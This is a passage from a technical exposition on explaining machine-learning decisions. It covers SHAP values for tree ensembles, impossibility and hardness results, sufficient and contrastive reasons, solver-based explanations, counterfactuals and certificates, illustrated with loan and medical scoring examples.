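The original TreeSHAP is path-dependent because the weights in step 2 come from the training cases at each node. They can give odd results when features are correlated. Suppose that, of 100 past applicants, 40 have both a high income and a clean record, 40 have neither, 10 have only a high income and 10 have only a clean record. A tree gives a score of 1 to applicants with both and 0 to the rest. The average score is 0.4, so for an applicant with both, TreeSHAP divides the remaining 0.6 between the two features.

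If the tree tests income first, TreeSHAP calculates v(income) at the high-income node, where 40 of 50 cases have a clean record, and gets 0.8. For v(record), it starts at the root, where half of all cases have a high income, and gets 0.5. Income's contribution is therefore ½(0.8 − 0.4) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.45, and the record's is 0.15.

A tree that tests the record first makes the same prediction for everyone but reverses the two values.

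| Version | Income | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests income first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests record first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Interventional values don't depend on how the tree is written. In their calculation, v(income) and v(record) are both 0.5, because half of the population has each feature. A later version of TreeSHAP, published in 2020, computes interventional values from a background sample of cases. According to Wettenstein and colleagues, this can take a lot of computation, and the path-dependent version remains the most widely used.

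Lundberg and colleagues presented the original algorithm as exact for conditional values. In this example it gives v(record) as 0.5, but the correct value is 0.8, because 40 of the 50 applicants with a clean record have a high income. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that computing exact conditional values over a real dataset is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Computer scientists know of no polynomial-time algorithm for such problems and doubt that one exists.

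The conditional and interventional versions agree in the table only because the example treats the two features symmetrically. With the same population and a model that uses only income, the applicant's score is 0.5 above the average. The interventional version attributes all of this difference to income. The conditional version attributes 0.35 to income and 0.15 to the record, because people with a clean record are more likely to have a high income. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the refused bank applicant needs the interventional values, while the cancer laboratory may prefer the conditional ones.

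Correlation also makes attributions depend on which model training produced. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models rank the features differently. If one model relies more on income and another relies more on the record, a ranking that stays the same for both must either be wrong about one model or leave the two features tied. This problem seems smaller in forests than in boosted trees. An informal argument in the paper suggests that the imbalance between two correlated features in a forest shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of trees.

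### Why a score is easier to explain than a decision

TreeSHAP is fast because a forest's score is a sum. Marzouk and colleagues show that Shapley values for such a score take polynomial time to compute in the interventional and baseline versions, and in the conditional version if the features are independent. A share of votes is also a sum, so the same result holds for hard voting if the analyst explains that share.

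The decision is different because the forest applies the threshold after adding up the trees' votes. In the loan forest, one tree's vote changes the decision only when the other two disagree, so an algorithm can't explain the decision by explaining each tree separately and adding the results.

Computing Shapley values for a forest's decision is #P-hard. The values add up to the applicant's decision minus the share of all possible inputs that the forest approves, so a fast way to compute them would also give that share quickly. Finding the share is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Suppose a formula has five conditions, such as "a or b or not c". We can build a small tree for each condition that votes yes when the condition holds, and add four trees that always vote no. Approval needs five of the nine votes, so the forest approves exactly the inputs that meet all five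 conditions, which are the formula's solutions. Marzouk and colleagues use nearly the same construction to show that even baseline values are NP-hard to compute for a forest's decision.

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved the converse for independent features, that an algorithm that quickly computes a model's average output can also be used to quickly compute its Shapley values. The method raises the probability that each feature has the applicant's value, calculates the model's average output, and repeats this for several different increases. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the total of v(S) over all sets S of each size, and these totals are enough to calculate the Shapley values.

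Shapley values for decisions can also be hard to compute in glass-box models. For example, a linear classifier might add up positive weights for the features an applicant has and approve if the total reaches a threshold. Marzouk and colleagues treat this kind of rule as a weighted vote. Determining whether a given voter can never change the result is co-NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast way to solve every case. If an applicant has all the features and the reference person has none, a feature's baseline Shapley value for the decision is zero exactly when the feature can never change the result, so computing the value is at least as hard as determining that.

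If the features in a logistic regression are independent, computing the Shapley values of the log-odds takes one subtraction and one multiplication per feature. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing the Shapley values of the probability is #P-hard. It is also #P-hard for the probabilities from boosted trees, because boosted trees with one split each can reproduce any logistic regression on yes/no features.

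These results concern exact answers in the worst case. If a linear classifier has small whole-number weights, as the sleep apnea score does, a program can easily find the exact values by counting how many sets of features of each size reach each total. For a forest, an analyst can estimate the values by sampling random feature orders and background cases. In each sample, adding the feature changes the decision by −1, 0 or 1, so the standard error with 10,000 samples is at most 0.01. But sampling can't distinguish a value of exactly zero from a very small one.

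### What would happen if a feature changed

Applicants often want to know how their score would change if one of their features changed. Exact Shapley values may not be enough to work this out. The table compares two models that each use two yes/no features. As before, the features are independent, and half of the population has each one.

| x₁ | x₂ | Product: x₁x₂ | Sum: −1/2 + 3x₁/4 + 3x₂/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
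| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

Both models have a mean prediction of 1/4, predict 1 for an applicant with both features, and give each feature a Shapley value of 3/8. But if the applicant loses the first feature, the score falls to 0 in the product model and only to 1/4 in the sum model. If the bank approves scores of 0.2 or more, the applicant then keeps the loan only under the sum model.

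Lundberg and colleagues' SHAP interaction values would distinguish the two models because they measure pair effects separately. The pair effect is 1/4 for the product and zero for the sum. But when features take many values, even this fuller breakdown describes the model only at the applicant's own values.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result about such questions. They imagine someone who sees only an applicant's attributions and has to choose between two descriptions of how the score responds to small changes in one feature. For example, the score might rise with income near the applicant's present income, or it might fall. The theorem has three conditions:

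- The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average. Linear means that in an additive model, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. Interventional Shapley values have both properties.
- The feature can take any value in an interval around the applicant's value, and some of the reference population lies in that interval but outside the small neighbourhood in question.
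- The possible models include functions that match either description inside the neighbourhood and consist of straight pieces outside it.

Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the attributions has a better guarantee than random guessing. The rule's lowest probability of being right over all models where the score rises, plus its lowest probability of being right over all models where the score falls, is at most 1. Ignoring the attributions and tossing a coin also gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

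The proof relies on the comparison with the average. Suppose the score depends only on income. The attribution for income is then the applicant's score minus the average score. We can give the average any value, and so give the attribution any value, by changing the model's scores only for people whose incomes are very different from the applicant's. A model whose score rises with income near the applicant's income can therefore produce the same attribution as one whose score falls there.

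Strictly, trees don't meet the third condition, because their predictions change in steps. But the same argument works if we change the prediction in a distant leaf.

The argument also applies to a glass-box model, since a function of income alone is already additive. The plot of the curve shows whether it rises, which the attribution alone does not. The theorem doesn't apply to a linear model, because its slope is the same everywhere. A reader who knows that the model is linear can find the coefficient by dividing the attribution by the difference between the applicant's income and the average, unless the applicant's income is exactly average, in which case the attribution is zero whatever the coefficient.

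A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the curves axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for certain reference populations, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could reveal which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. Shapley values did little better than guessing. Simpler local methods, including LIME and the network's gradient, sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method beat chance by much on images. The tests didn't include forests, for which the gradient is no help because it is zero almost everywhere.

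These mistakes can affect real decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated benefit of a treatment. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again instead. For a specific change to one applicant's data, one extra query to a forest shows exactly how its prediction changes.

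### When an irrelevant feature gets the largest value

A more fundamental objection is that Shapley values can be nonzero for features that don't matter for the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of facts that guarantees the prediction. By this definition, A's employment history is irrelevant to the loan approval, because income and record guarantee approval without it. Its Shapley value for the decision is still −1/6.

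An irrelevant feature can get the largest value. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with a decision tree over four yes/no features. The tree predicts 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. A bank could use such a tree to flag an application for review when the applicant is a new customer and exactly one of three documents is missing.

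Suppose a new customer submits all three documents. The tree doesn't flag the application, and it wouldn't flag anyone else with complete documents either. Being a new customer is therefore irrelevant. With all 16 inputs equally common, the Shapley values are:

- New customer: 11/64, or about +0.172
- Each of the three complete documents: −23/192, or about −0.120

The irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms because Shapley values also count stages at which the analyst hasn't revealed all the documents. Before the analyst reveals anything, the chance of a flag is 3/16, and learning that the customer is new doubles it to 3/8. If the analyst has already seen one or two complete documents, the same fact raises the chance from 1/4 to 1/2. The fact makes no difference only when it is revealed last, which happens in a quarter of the orders. Its average contribution is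 therefore ¼ × 3/16 + ½ × 1/4 = 11/64.

To find out how common this is, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 99.67% of them, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero Shapley value for at least one input. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for some input, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest absolute value for some input. This last problem is much rarer when each input is counted separately, occurring in 1,664 of 1,048,544 pairs of function and input, or about 0.16%. Most of these functions look nothing like a model trained on real data, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how often a bank's forest would have the problem.

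A feature that determines a prediction can also receive a Shapley value of zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, describe a small regression tree whose output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is 3/2 when feature 2 is 1, and −1/2 when feature 2 is 0. For an input where both features are 1, feature 1 alone fixes the output, but its Shapley value is zero and feature 2's is 1/4. Revealing feature 1 first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and revealing it second lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, so the two effects cancel.

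Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that Shapley values are inadequate for explaining predictions. One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. A fact is relevant if it can be needed to guarantee the result, while its Shapley value is how much it moves the expected result, on average, as more facts come in. Being a new customer does raise the chance of a flag for someone whose documents the bank hasn't checked, so +0.172 is correct as a measure of that fact's average effect on the expected result.

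Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, draw a similar distinction but treat it as the source of the fault. They compare features to voters. Measures of voting power quantify how likely a voter is to be critical to a winning coalition, while SHAP is based on the model's expected output and does not account for whether a feature is critical.

I think the reply justifies the mathematics but not the usual reading of the bar chart. A customer who asks why the bank didn't flag the application would naturally take the longest bar as the main reason. Here, that bar represents a fact that made a flag more likely and had no effect once the documents were complete.

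*Towards trustable SHAP scores* keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function, so that v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. For numerical outputs, the features only have to keep the prediction within a chosen margin. A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the document example, each document gets 1/3 and new-customer status gets 0. In the regression tree, only feature 1 gets a nonzero score.

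Computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time. The same paper therefore suggests a change that is easier to compute, which replaces the model's output with a yes/no answer to whether the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees with 112 inputs in total, the SHAP package ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. But the modified version has no guarantee, and for a model with only two classes it leaves the size of every exact Shapley value unchanged.

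An applicant might also want to know which facts counted against them, but the corrected scores can't show this because they are never negative. For applicant A, income and record get 1/2 each and employment gets 0. These numbers correctly describe what secured the approval, but they don't show that the short employment history lowered A's score.

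## Which facts were enough for a decision, and what would reverse it

An applicant who asks why a bank refused a loan may want a plainer answer than a list of each fact's contribution. The bank could name the facts that were enough to settle the decision, or the facts that would have to be different to reverse it. Both kinds of answer have exact definitions that apply to any model that makes decisions.

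### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Let f(x) be the model's decision for an applicant x. A set S of features is a sufficient reason if f(z) = f(x) for every possible input z that has the same values as x on S. It is minimal if dropping any feature from S would break this guarantee. A set C is a contrastive reason if some input that differs from x only on features in C gets a different decision. It is minimal if no smaller part of C can reverse the decision.

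In the loan forest, where two good features are enough for approval, applicant A's only minimal sufficient reason is {income, record}. Losing either one would reverse the approval, so the minimal contrastive reasons are {income} and {record}. An applicant with all three good features has three minimal sufficient reasons, one for each pair of features. The minimal contrastive reasons are the same three pairs, because this applicant would have to lose two good features to be refused.

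Each type of reason determines the other. A sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Otherwise we could reverse the decision by changing the features in the contrastive reason while leaving the sufficient reason untouched. Conversely, if a set of facts is not sufficient, some change to the remaining features reverses the decision, so the set shares no feature with at least one contrastive reason. The minimal sufficient reasons are therefore the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive reason, and the minimal contrastive reasons are the minimal sets that share a feature with every sufficient reason. According to *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021), Ignatiev and colleagues proved this duality in 2020, building on Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults.

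A decision can have many minimal reasons of different sizes, even in a very simple model. The sleep apnea score refers patients with more than 1 point. A man of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 has 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 points, and a woman with the same data would have 6 fewer. His reasons are as follows:

- **Minimal contrastive reasons:** {sex, age}, {sex, hypertension} and {age, hypertension, index}.
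- **Minimal sufficient reasons:** {sex, age}, {sex, hypertension}, {sex, index} and {age, hypertension}.

One doctor could correctly tell him that the score led to his referral because he is a man over 60, and another could correctly say it was because he is over 60 and has hypertension. The third contrastive reason is minimal but not the smallest. This difference greatly affects how hard a reason is to find.

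### Facts on a path that played no part

Reading a transparent model does not always reveal a minimal reason for a decision. In the six-leaf tree that makes the same decisions as the loan forest, applicant B's path is "high income, past default and long employment, so approve". High income and long employment together are enough for approval, so B may be puzzled to see a past default among the reasons.

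Rearranging the tree would only move the problem to a different applicant. Whichever feature the root tests, the forest approves an applicant who lacks it but has the other two. That applicant's path still begins by testing the missing feature, which is irrelevant to the approval.

A path through a decision tree can contain many more tests than the decision needed. Suppose a bank accepts any one of 20 documents as proof of identity, and a tree checks them in order. If a customer has only the last document, the path contains 20 tests, 19 of them about missing documents, although one fact was enough. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) credits Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva with the general result that a path can contain arbitrarily many more features than a sufficient reason.

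Rule lists can mislead in two ways at once. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives a list over six yes/no features that begins like this:

1. If x₁ and x₃, predict 1.
2. Otherwise, if x₂, x₄ and x₆, predict 0.
3. Otherwise, if x₃ but not x₁, predict 1.

When x₁ and x₂ are "no" and the other features are "yes", rule 3 applies, and the only minimal sufficient reason for the prediction is {x₂, x₃}. A reader would instead give x₁ and x₃ as the reasons, because rule 3 applies. But x₁ is irrelevant, because with x₁ = "yes" the first rule would make the same prediction. The missing feature, x₂, is essential, because with x₂ = "yes" the second rule would predict 0.

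Marques-Silva concludes that trees and rule lists are not interpretable in the sense of giving short explanations without surplus facts. This standard is narrower than Rudin's or Lipton's, and a tree can fail it even if a person can follow every step. A readable tree may therefore need a second procedure after training to remove the surplus facts, but for a single tree this procedure is quick and exact. To check whether a set of facts is sufficient, a program follows both branches at every test on a feature outside the set and checks whether all the leaves it reaches give the same decision. It can start with B's full path and try dropping one feature at a time. It can drop the record without changing the decision, but not income or employment, so the remaining set is {income, employment}.

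### What makes a reason hard to find

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the work grows with the size of the input. Four classes are relevant here:

- **P** contains problems that a program can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size.
- **NP** contains yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly. For example, if changing three features can reverse a decision, the changed input is the proof.
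- **coNP** contains problems in which every "no" has such a proof. If a set of facts is not sufficient, one input with the same facts and a different decision proves it.
- **Σ₂ᵖ** contains problems with one hard question inside another. Is there a sufficient reason with at most five facts? Even if someone proposes five facts, checking that they are sufficient may be a hard coNP problem.

A problem is complete for a complexity class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete and coNP-complete ones. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses these classes to compare single models with voting ensembles.

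| Question | One tree | Tree ensemble | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these facts sufficient? | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most d features reverse the decision? | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most d facts? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

To find which facts were enough for a linear model's decision, a program only has to rank the features by how much changing each one could count against that decision. In the sleep apnea example, the man could lose 6 points through sex, 4 through age, 4 through hypertension and 2 through his index, 16 in total. He has 10 points and the referral requires at least 2, so he can lose 8 and still be referred. Holding sex fixed leaves 10 points at risk, which is too many. Holding age fixed as well leaves 6, so these two facts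 are enough. The same ranking gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision, since altering sex and age removes 10 points.

In a single tree, finding the smallest change is also easy. For each leaf with the opposite decision, a program counts how many features the applicant would have to change to reach it, then picks the lowest count. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder because the chosen facts must together rule out all of those leaves. One fact may rule out several leaves, and choosing the fewest facts that rule them all out is an NP-complete problem. A program can still quickly find a minimal reason, though it may not be the smallest, by dropping features one at a time, as it did for B.

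Combining trees into a forest makes it computationally hard even to check whether a set of facts was enough for a decision. The proof, like the one for Shapley values of decisions, uses a forest that has one small tree for each condition in a logical formula and approves exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula. Suppose the forest refuses an input. No facts are needed to guarantee that refusal if the forest refuses every input, and checking this is the same as checking whether the formula has no solution.

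This construction also shows why keeping the trees small does not make the problem easier. A condition such as "a or b or not c" needs a tree with only four leaves, yet formulas made of such conditions are hard to solve. Each tree is easy to read, and the difficulty comes entirely from finding inputs that satisfy many trees at once.

Limiting the number of trees helps. With k trees of m leaves each, a program can check every combination of one leaf per tree in time roughly proportional to mᵏ. Three trees of 64 leaves have 262,144 combinations, which a computer can check easily. A hundred trees with only eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the method is useless for an ordinary forest. Bassan and colleagues' results make it unlikely that any algorithm can avoid an exponent that grows with the number of trees. They advise people who need such explanations to use fewer, deeper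 trees, although a forest with few trees loses some of the benefit of voting.

Combining just two linear models can make the check hard. One model can vote for approval when a weighted total is at least T, and the other when it is at most T. If approval needs both votes, a person is approved only when the total is exactly T. Deciding whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to exactly T is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. The hard cases involve very long numbers, however, so the check would be easy for two scoring systems with small whole-number points.

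Some readable models are as hard to explain as ensembles. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding even a minimal sufficient reason, let alone a smallest one, is coNP-hard for a single rule list. A list such as "if condition 1, approve; otherwise, if condition 2, approve; and so on; otherwise refuse" can represent a logical formula directly, but rewriting it as a tree that tests one feature at a time may require exponentially many leaves. The problem becomes manageable when the list has few rules, so a list short enough to read in full should also be easy for a program to explain.

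### Additive models

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) extends the comparison to additive models. When each feature takes a limited number of values, as in the bins of an explainable boosting machine (EBM), the method for linear models works almost unchanged. A program looks up the worst value in each curve, ranks the features by how far each could move the applicant's score, and then proceeds as it would for a linear model. Checking a sufficient reason, finding a smallest one and finding a smallest change all take time proportional to the size of the model.

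Other questions about the same lookup tables remain hard. Determining whether a feature can ever change anybody's decision is coNP-complete. If the feature's curve is flat, it can't. If the curve rises slightly, the answer depends on whether some combination of the other features brings the score close enough to the threshold for the rise to change the decision. Calculating what fraction of the inputs with certain facts in common get the same decision is #P-complete, though a program can do it efficiently if the scores are small whole numbers.

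The paper also classifies sufficient and contrastive reasons for EBMs as hard when features are continuous or have very long ranges of values, but its proof is flawed. The proof encodes many yes/no variables as the binary digits of one number x, and uses the test x ≥ 2ʲ to read a digit. For example, 4 passes the test for the twos digit because it is greater than 2, but that digit is zero in its binary form, 100. A curve made of trees on one feature can change only at the trees' thresholds, so a program can always list its values, and these questions stay easy.

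The paper leaves open what happens when an EBM includes functions of two features, but the worst case follows from a well-known NP-complete problem. Given a list of conditions on two yes/no features each, such as "a or not b", the problem is to decide whether some input meets at least K of them. An EBM with a table for each pair of features can award one point per condition met and approve the inputs that score at least K. Deciding whether it approves any input is then the same problem, so checking a sufficient reason for a refusal can be as hard for an EBM with pairs as for a forest. This difficulty does not arise if no feature belongs to more than one pair, because a program can treat each pair as a single feature with more values.

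### Explaining real forests with a solver

Hardness results concern the worst forest that anyone could construct, and forests trained on real data may be much easier. Izza and Marques-Silva tested this with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values satisfying a logical formula. Their method translates the forest as follows:

1. Collect all the thresholds that the forest uses for each numerical feature. Give each interval between them a true/false variable, since the exact value inside an interval has no effect.
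2. Turn every path of every tree into a statement that if its tests hold, the tree votes for the class in its leaf.
3. Require enough votes for some other class to win.
4. Add the applicant's facts as statements that can be dropped later.

If the solver proves that no values satisfy all these statements, the facts are sufficient. The program then drops one fact at a time and runs the solver again. For applicant A, it first drops the employment history. The solver finds no refused applicant with a high income and a clean record, so the employment history stays out. Without the record, the solver finds a refused applicant who has only a high income, so the record goes back in. Income goes back in for the same reason. The result, after one solver call per fact, is {income, record}.

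Izza and Marques-Silva used this method to compute minimal sufficient reasons for forests trained on 32 public datasets, with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 26 classes. Each forest had 100 trees of depth three to eight. On a laptop, computing a reason took less than a second on average for all but three datasets. On one of the slower datasets, with 64 features and ten classes, the average was 2.78 seconds and the longest run took 14.64 seconds. Trying all combinations of leaves would have been infeasible for any of these forests.

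The solver was faster than Anchor on 8,438 of 8,746 cases, and Anchor took about 14 times as long on average. Anchor, a method from the creators of LIME, samples inputs to find a rule under which the prediction rarely changes. The solver's reasons are also guaranteed to be sufficient for the prediction. According to Marques-Silva, the vast majority of the feature sets that methods like Anchor report are not sufficient. This is a serious fault if the user takes them as guarantees, though Anchor is designed to find only rules that hold with high probability. Anchor also has the advantage that it only needs to query the forest, while the solver needs access to the whole forest.

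Izza and Marques-Silva had to modify scikit-learn to use Breiman's voting rule for the forests in this test. Forests that average probabilities, and boosted trees, would require arithmetic in the formula. Earlier work on boosted trees used solvers for logic with arithmetic or for integer programming. Izza and Marques-Silva also tried a formula with arithmetic on forests. It performed about as well as the earlier methods for boosted trees, but pure logic was much faster. In 2022, Ignatiev and colleagues used MaxSAT solvers, which satisfy as many optional statements as possible. These solvers are well suited to finding a smallest change, because the program can require a different decision and make "this feature keeps its value" optional for every feature.

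For most forests, finding a smallest sufficient reason still takes too long to be practical. Audemard and colleagues tried 250 cases from each of 15 datasets, with a limit of ten minutes per case, and found a smallest sufficient reason for only ten cases, all from the COMPAS data. A bank that uses a forest can therefore give a minimal reason, which is a list with no surplus facts, but it usually can't prove that no shorter list exists.

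Audemard and colleagues also propose a kind of reason that takes less computation to find, which they call a majoritary reason. It fixes the votes of a particular majority of the trees, so a program can check each tree separately. It can include facts that the forest's decision doesn't need. In their example, a forest of three trees recognises a type of orchid from its fragrance, leaves, flower size and pattern of growth. For one flower, the fragrance and pattern of growth are sufficient, because at least two trees always vote yes, but not always the same two. A majoritary reason needs a third fact to fix the votes of two particular trees.

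In the experiments, majoritary reasons were usually slightly shorter than the minimal sufficient reasons from a solver, even though majoritary reasons are also sufficient and may contain surplus facts. This is probably because the researchers kept the shortest majoritary reason from 50 random orders of dropping facts, but ran the solver only once. Trying several orders with the solver might shorten its reasons too.

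### Impossible applicants and long lists

A sufficient reason has to hold for every input in the stated domain, including inputs that could never occur. Suppose a forest has three trees, and each checks one fact about an applicant: high yearly income, high monthly income or a clean record. Two votes are enough for approval. An applicant with a high income and a past default gets two votes. The only minimal sufficient reason for approval is {yearly income, monthly income}, because the forest would refuse someone with a high yearly income, a low monthly income and a past default. No such person exists, so in practice either income figure would be enough.

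Contrastive reasons have the opposite fault: they can leave out facts that would also have to change. In this example, {yearly income} is a contrastive reason on its own, although nobody can change their yearly income without also changing their monthly income.

The remedy is to restrict which inputs are considered. If the program adds a rule that the two incomes are either both high or both low, either income alone is sufficient for the decision, and the only minimal contrastive reason contains both. State and colleagues let users of their decision-tree tool write such background knowledge as linear constraints. The guarantee then covers only inputs that meet the constraints, so it can fail if a clerk mistypes one of the incomes. Many real relationships are also only tendencies, and a constraint that excludes unusual applicants would remove the guarantee from those who may need it most.

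Another objection is that sufficient reasons can be very long. Suppose a forest has 100 one-split trees, each voting on a different yes/no feature, and approval requires 51 votes. For an applicant with 60 yeses, every minimal sufficient reason lists 51 facts, and there are nearly 15 billion such lists. The smallest change that reverses the decision involves only ten features. A point-scoring system with 100 equal items and the same threshold would have exactly the same reasons, so the length comes from the decision rule, not the forest. Here, "60 of 100 points, with 51 needed" is a much better explanation than any list of sufficient facts.

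Researchers have proposed probabilistic reasons to address both objections. A probabilistic reason is a set of facts that keeps the decision the same with probability at least δ, such as 0.95, when the other features vary according to a stated distribution. If each of the 100 features is independently "yes" half the time, fixing 17 of them at "yes" makes approval 96% likely, while guaranteeing approval requires fixing 51. A realistic distribution also gives little weight to rare combinations and none to impossible ones.

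The shorter list has drawbacks. The reason depends on a population, and as Günther and colleagues' results show, a rule that allows exceptions may not determine the decision for a particular person. Calculating the probability exactly takes polynomial time for a single tree if the features are independent, but it is #P-complete for a forest and even for a linear model, though an analyst can estimate it by sampling.

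A probabilistic reason can also stop being a reason when we add facts to it. Suppose the three features in the loan forest are independent and half of applicants have each one. A's high income alone makes approval 75% likely, so it is a reason at δ = 0.75. Adding A's short employment lowers the likelihood to 50%, so the two facts together are not a reason. A sufficient reason stays sufficient when we add more of the applicant's facts, so we can find a minimal one by dropping one fact at a time. This method can fail for probabilistic reasons, because a smaller set might still qualify even when no single fact can be dropped.

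### When a counterfactual is useful advice

A contrastive reason identifies which features to change, and a counterfactual adds the new values. State and colleagues trace its use in this field to Wachter and colleagues, who in 2017 proposed searching for an input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f is the model's output, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the applicant's present data. A larger λ gives more weight to reaching the desired output, while d keeps the change small. Gradually adjusting x′ works badly for a forest, so it is better to try the trees' thresholds directly. If the forest tests whether income is at least $35,000, an applicant with $31,000 would still fail that test at $34,000 and needs only $35,000 to pass.

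Finding a small change that reverses a decision may require only queries to the model. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that with yes/no features, a program can try every set of up to k changes on any model. For 30 features and up to three changes, this takes 4,525 queries. Someone who can't see inside the model can therefore find the smallest change exactly if it involves few features. A single query can confirm that the change reverses the decision, but no single query can confirm that a set of facts was enough for the original decision.

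The "closest" counterfactual depends on how d compares different features. The model doesn't determine whether earning $4,000 more is a smaller change than staying two more years in the same job, and two applicants may reasonably disagree. Some methods therefore offer several different counterfactuals. State and colleagues' tool can also describe a range of inputs. In their example of a cup of water in a room at −10 degrees, it finds that the prediction is "liquid" whenever the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees.

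Many exact counterfactuals are useless as advice. For example, the loan forest might refuse an applicant with a high income because of a past default and short employment. Either a clean record or long employment would be enough to reverse the refusal, but the applicant can only act on the second, by staying in a job. A counterfactual that requires the applicant to be younger or of a different sex would also be useless as advice, although it might reveal something important about the model. Wachter and colleagues' original method has no way to exclude such changes, but State and colleagues list several later methods that accept constraints, including DiCE and MACE.

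Advice also has to allow for other changes while the applicant follows it. A counterfactual holds the other features fixed, but someone who stays in a job for five years also gets older and may earn more or less. The bank can make its advice safer by adding a sufficient reason for the new decision. Here, a high income and long employment guarantee approval whatever happens to the record, so the applicant knows the guarantee depends on keeping the high income. The guarantee applies only while the bank keeps the same model. If the bank retrains the forest before the applicant returns, the advice may no longer work unless the bank has promised to honour it.

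## What can be proved about every possible input

The guarantee from a sufficient reason covers only inputs that share certain facts with one applicant. A bank or its regulator may want a guarantee that covers every possible applicant. A certificate can provide this, because it is a proof that a stated property of a model holds for every input in a stated domain. Testing isn't enough, because the model may fail on a case that nobody tried.

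A certificate specifies a model, a property and a domain. The model is a particular trained function, with its exact thresholds and leaf values, so a retrained forest needs a new proof. The property is a statement that is either true or false of that function. The domain, written D below, is a set of inputs, such as all incomes up to $1 million combined with all ages from 18 to 100. A proof over that domain doesn't cover an applicant aged 101.

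### Three properties written as formulas

In these formulas, F(x) is the model's score for input x and f(x) is its decision.

- Monotonicity in feature j: for all x and z in D that differ only in feature j, if xⱼ ≤ zⱼ, then F(x) ≤ F(z). For example, a higher income never lowers the score.
- Robustness at x: for all z in D, if |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i, then f(z) = f(x). For example, a small error in the recorded income can't change this applicant's decision.
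- No effect of the protected features S: for all x and z in D that agree on every feature outside S, f(x) = f(z). For example, two applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, use the term "causal discrimination" for cases where a protected feature changes a decision. They note that a bank may be able to rule it out for some of the possible inputs. For instance, gender might never affect decisions about customers who earn over $4,000 a month, even if it affects decisions about some who earn less.

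A model that uses income can't be robust at every input x, because its decision must change at some income. If it approves incomes of $35,000 or more, for example, applicants with $34,999 and $35,001 get different decisions. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a definition of robustness by Athavale and colleagues that covers only confident predictions, such as those where the model gives one class a probability above 0.7.

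### Proofs from the form of the model

A linear score never decreases as a feature increases exactly when that feature's coefficient is zero or positive. Changes of up to εᵢ in each feature i can move the score by at most |β₁|ε₁ + … + |βₚ|εₚ. If a model adds 0.00002 to the score for each dollar of income, an error of $2,000 moves the score by 0.04, which cannot change the decision for anyone whose score is more than 0.04 from the threshold.

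The sleep apnea score is just as easy to check. A higher body mass index can only add points, so the score is monotone in the index. The score also subtracts 6 points for being female. A man of 65 with no other risk factors scores 4 and gets a referral, while an otherwise identical woman scores −2 and doesn't. This pair is a counterexample to the claim that sex has no effect.

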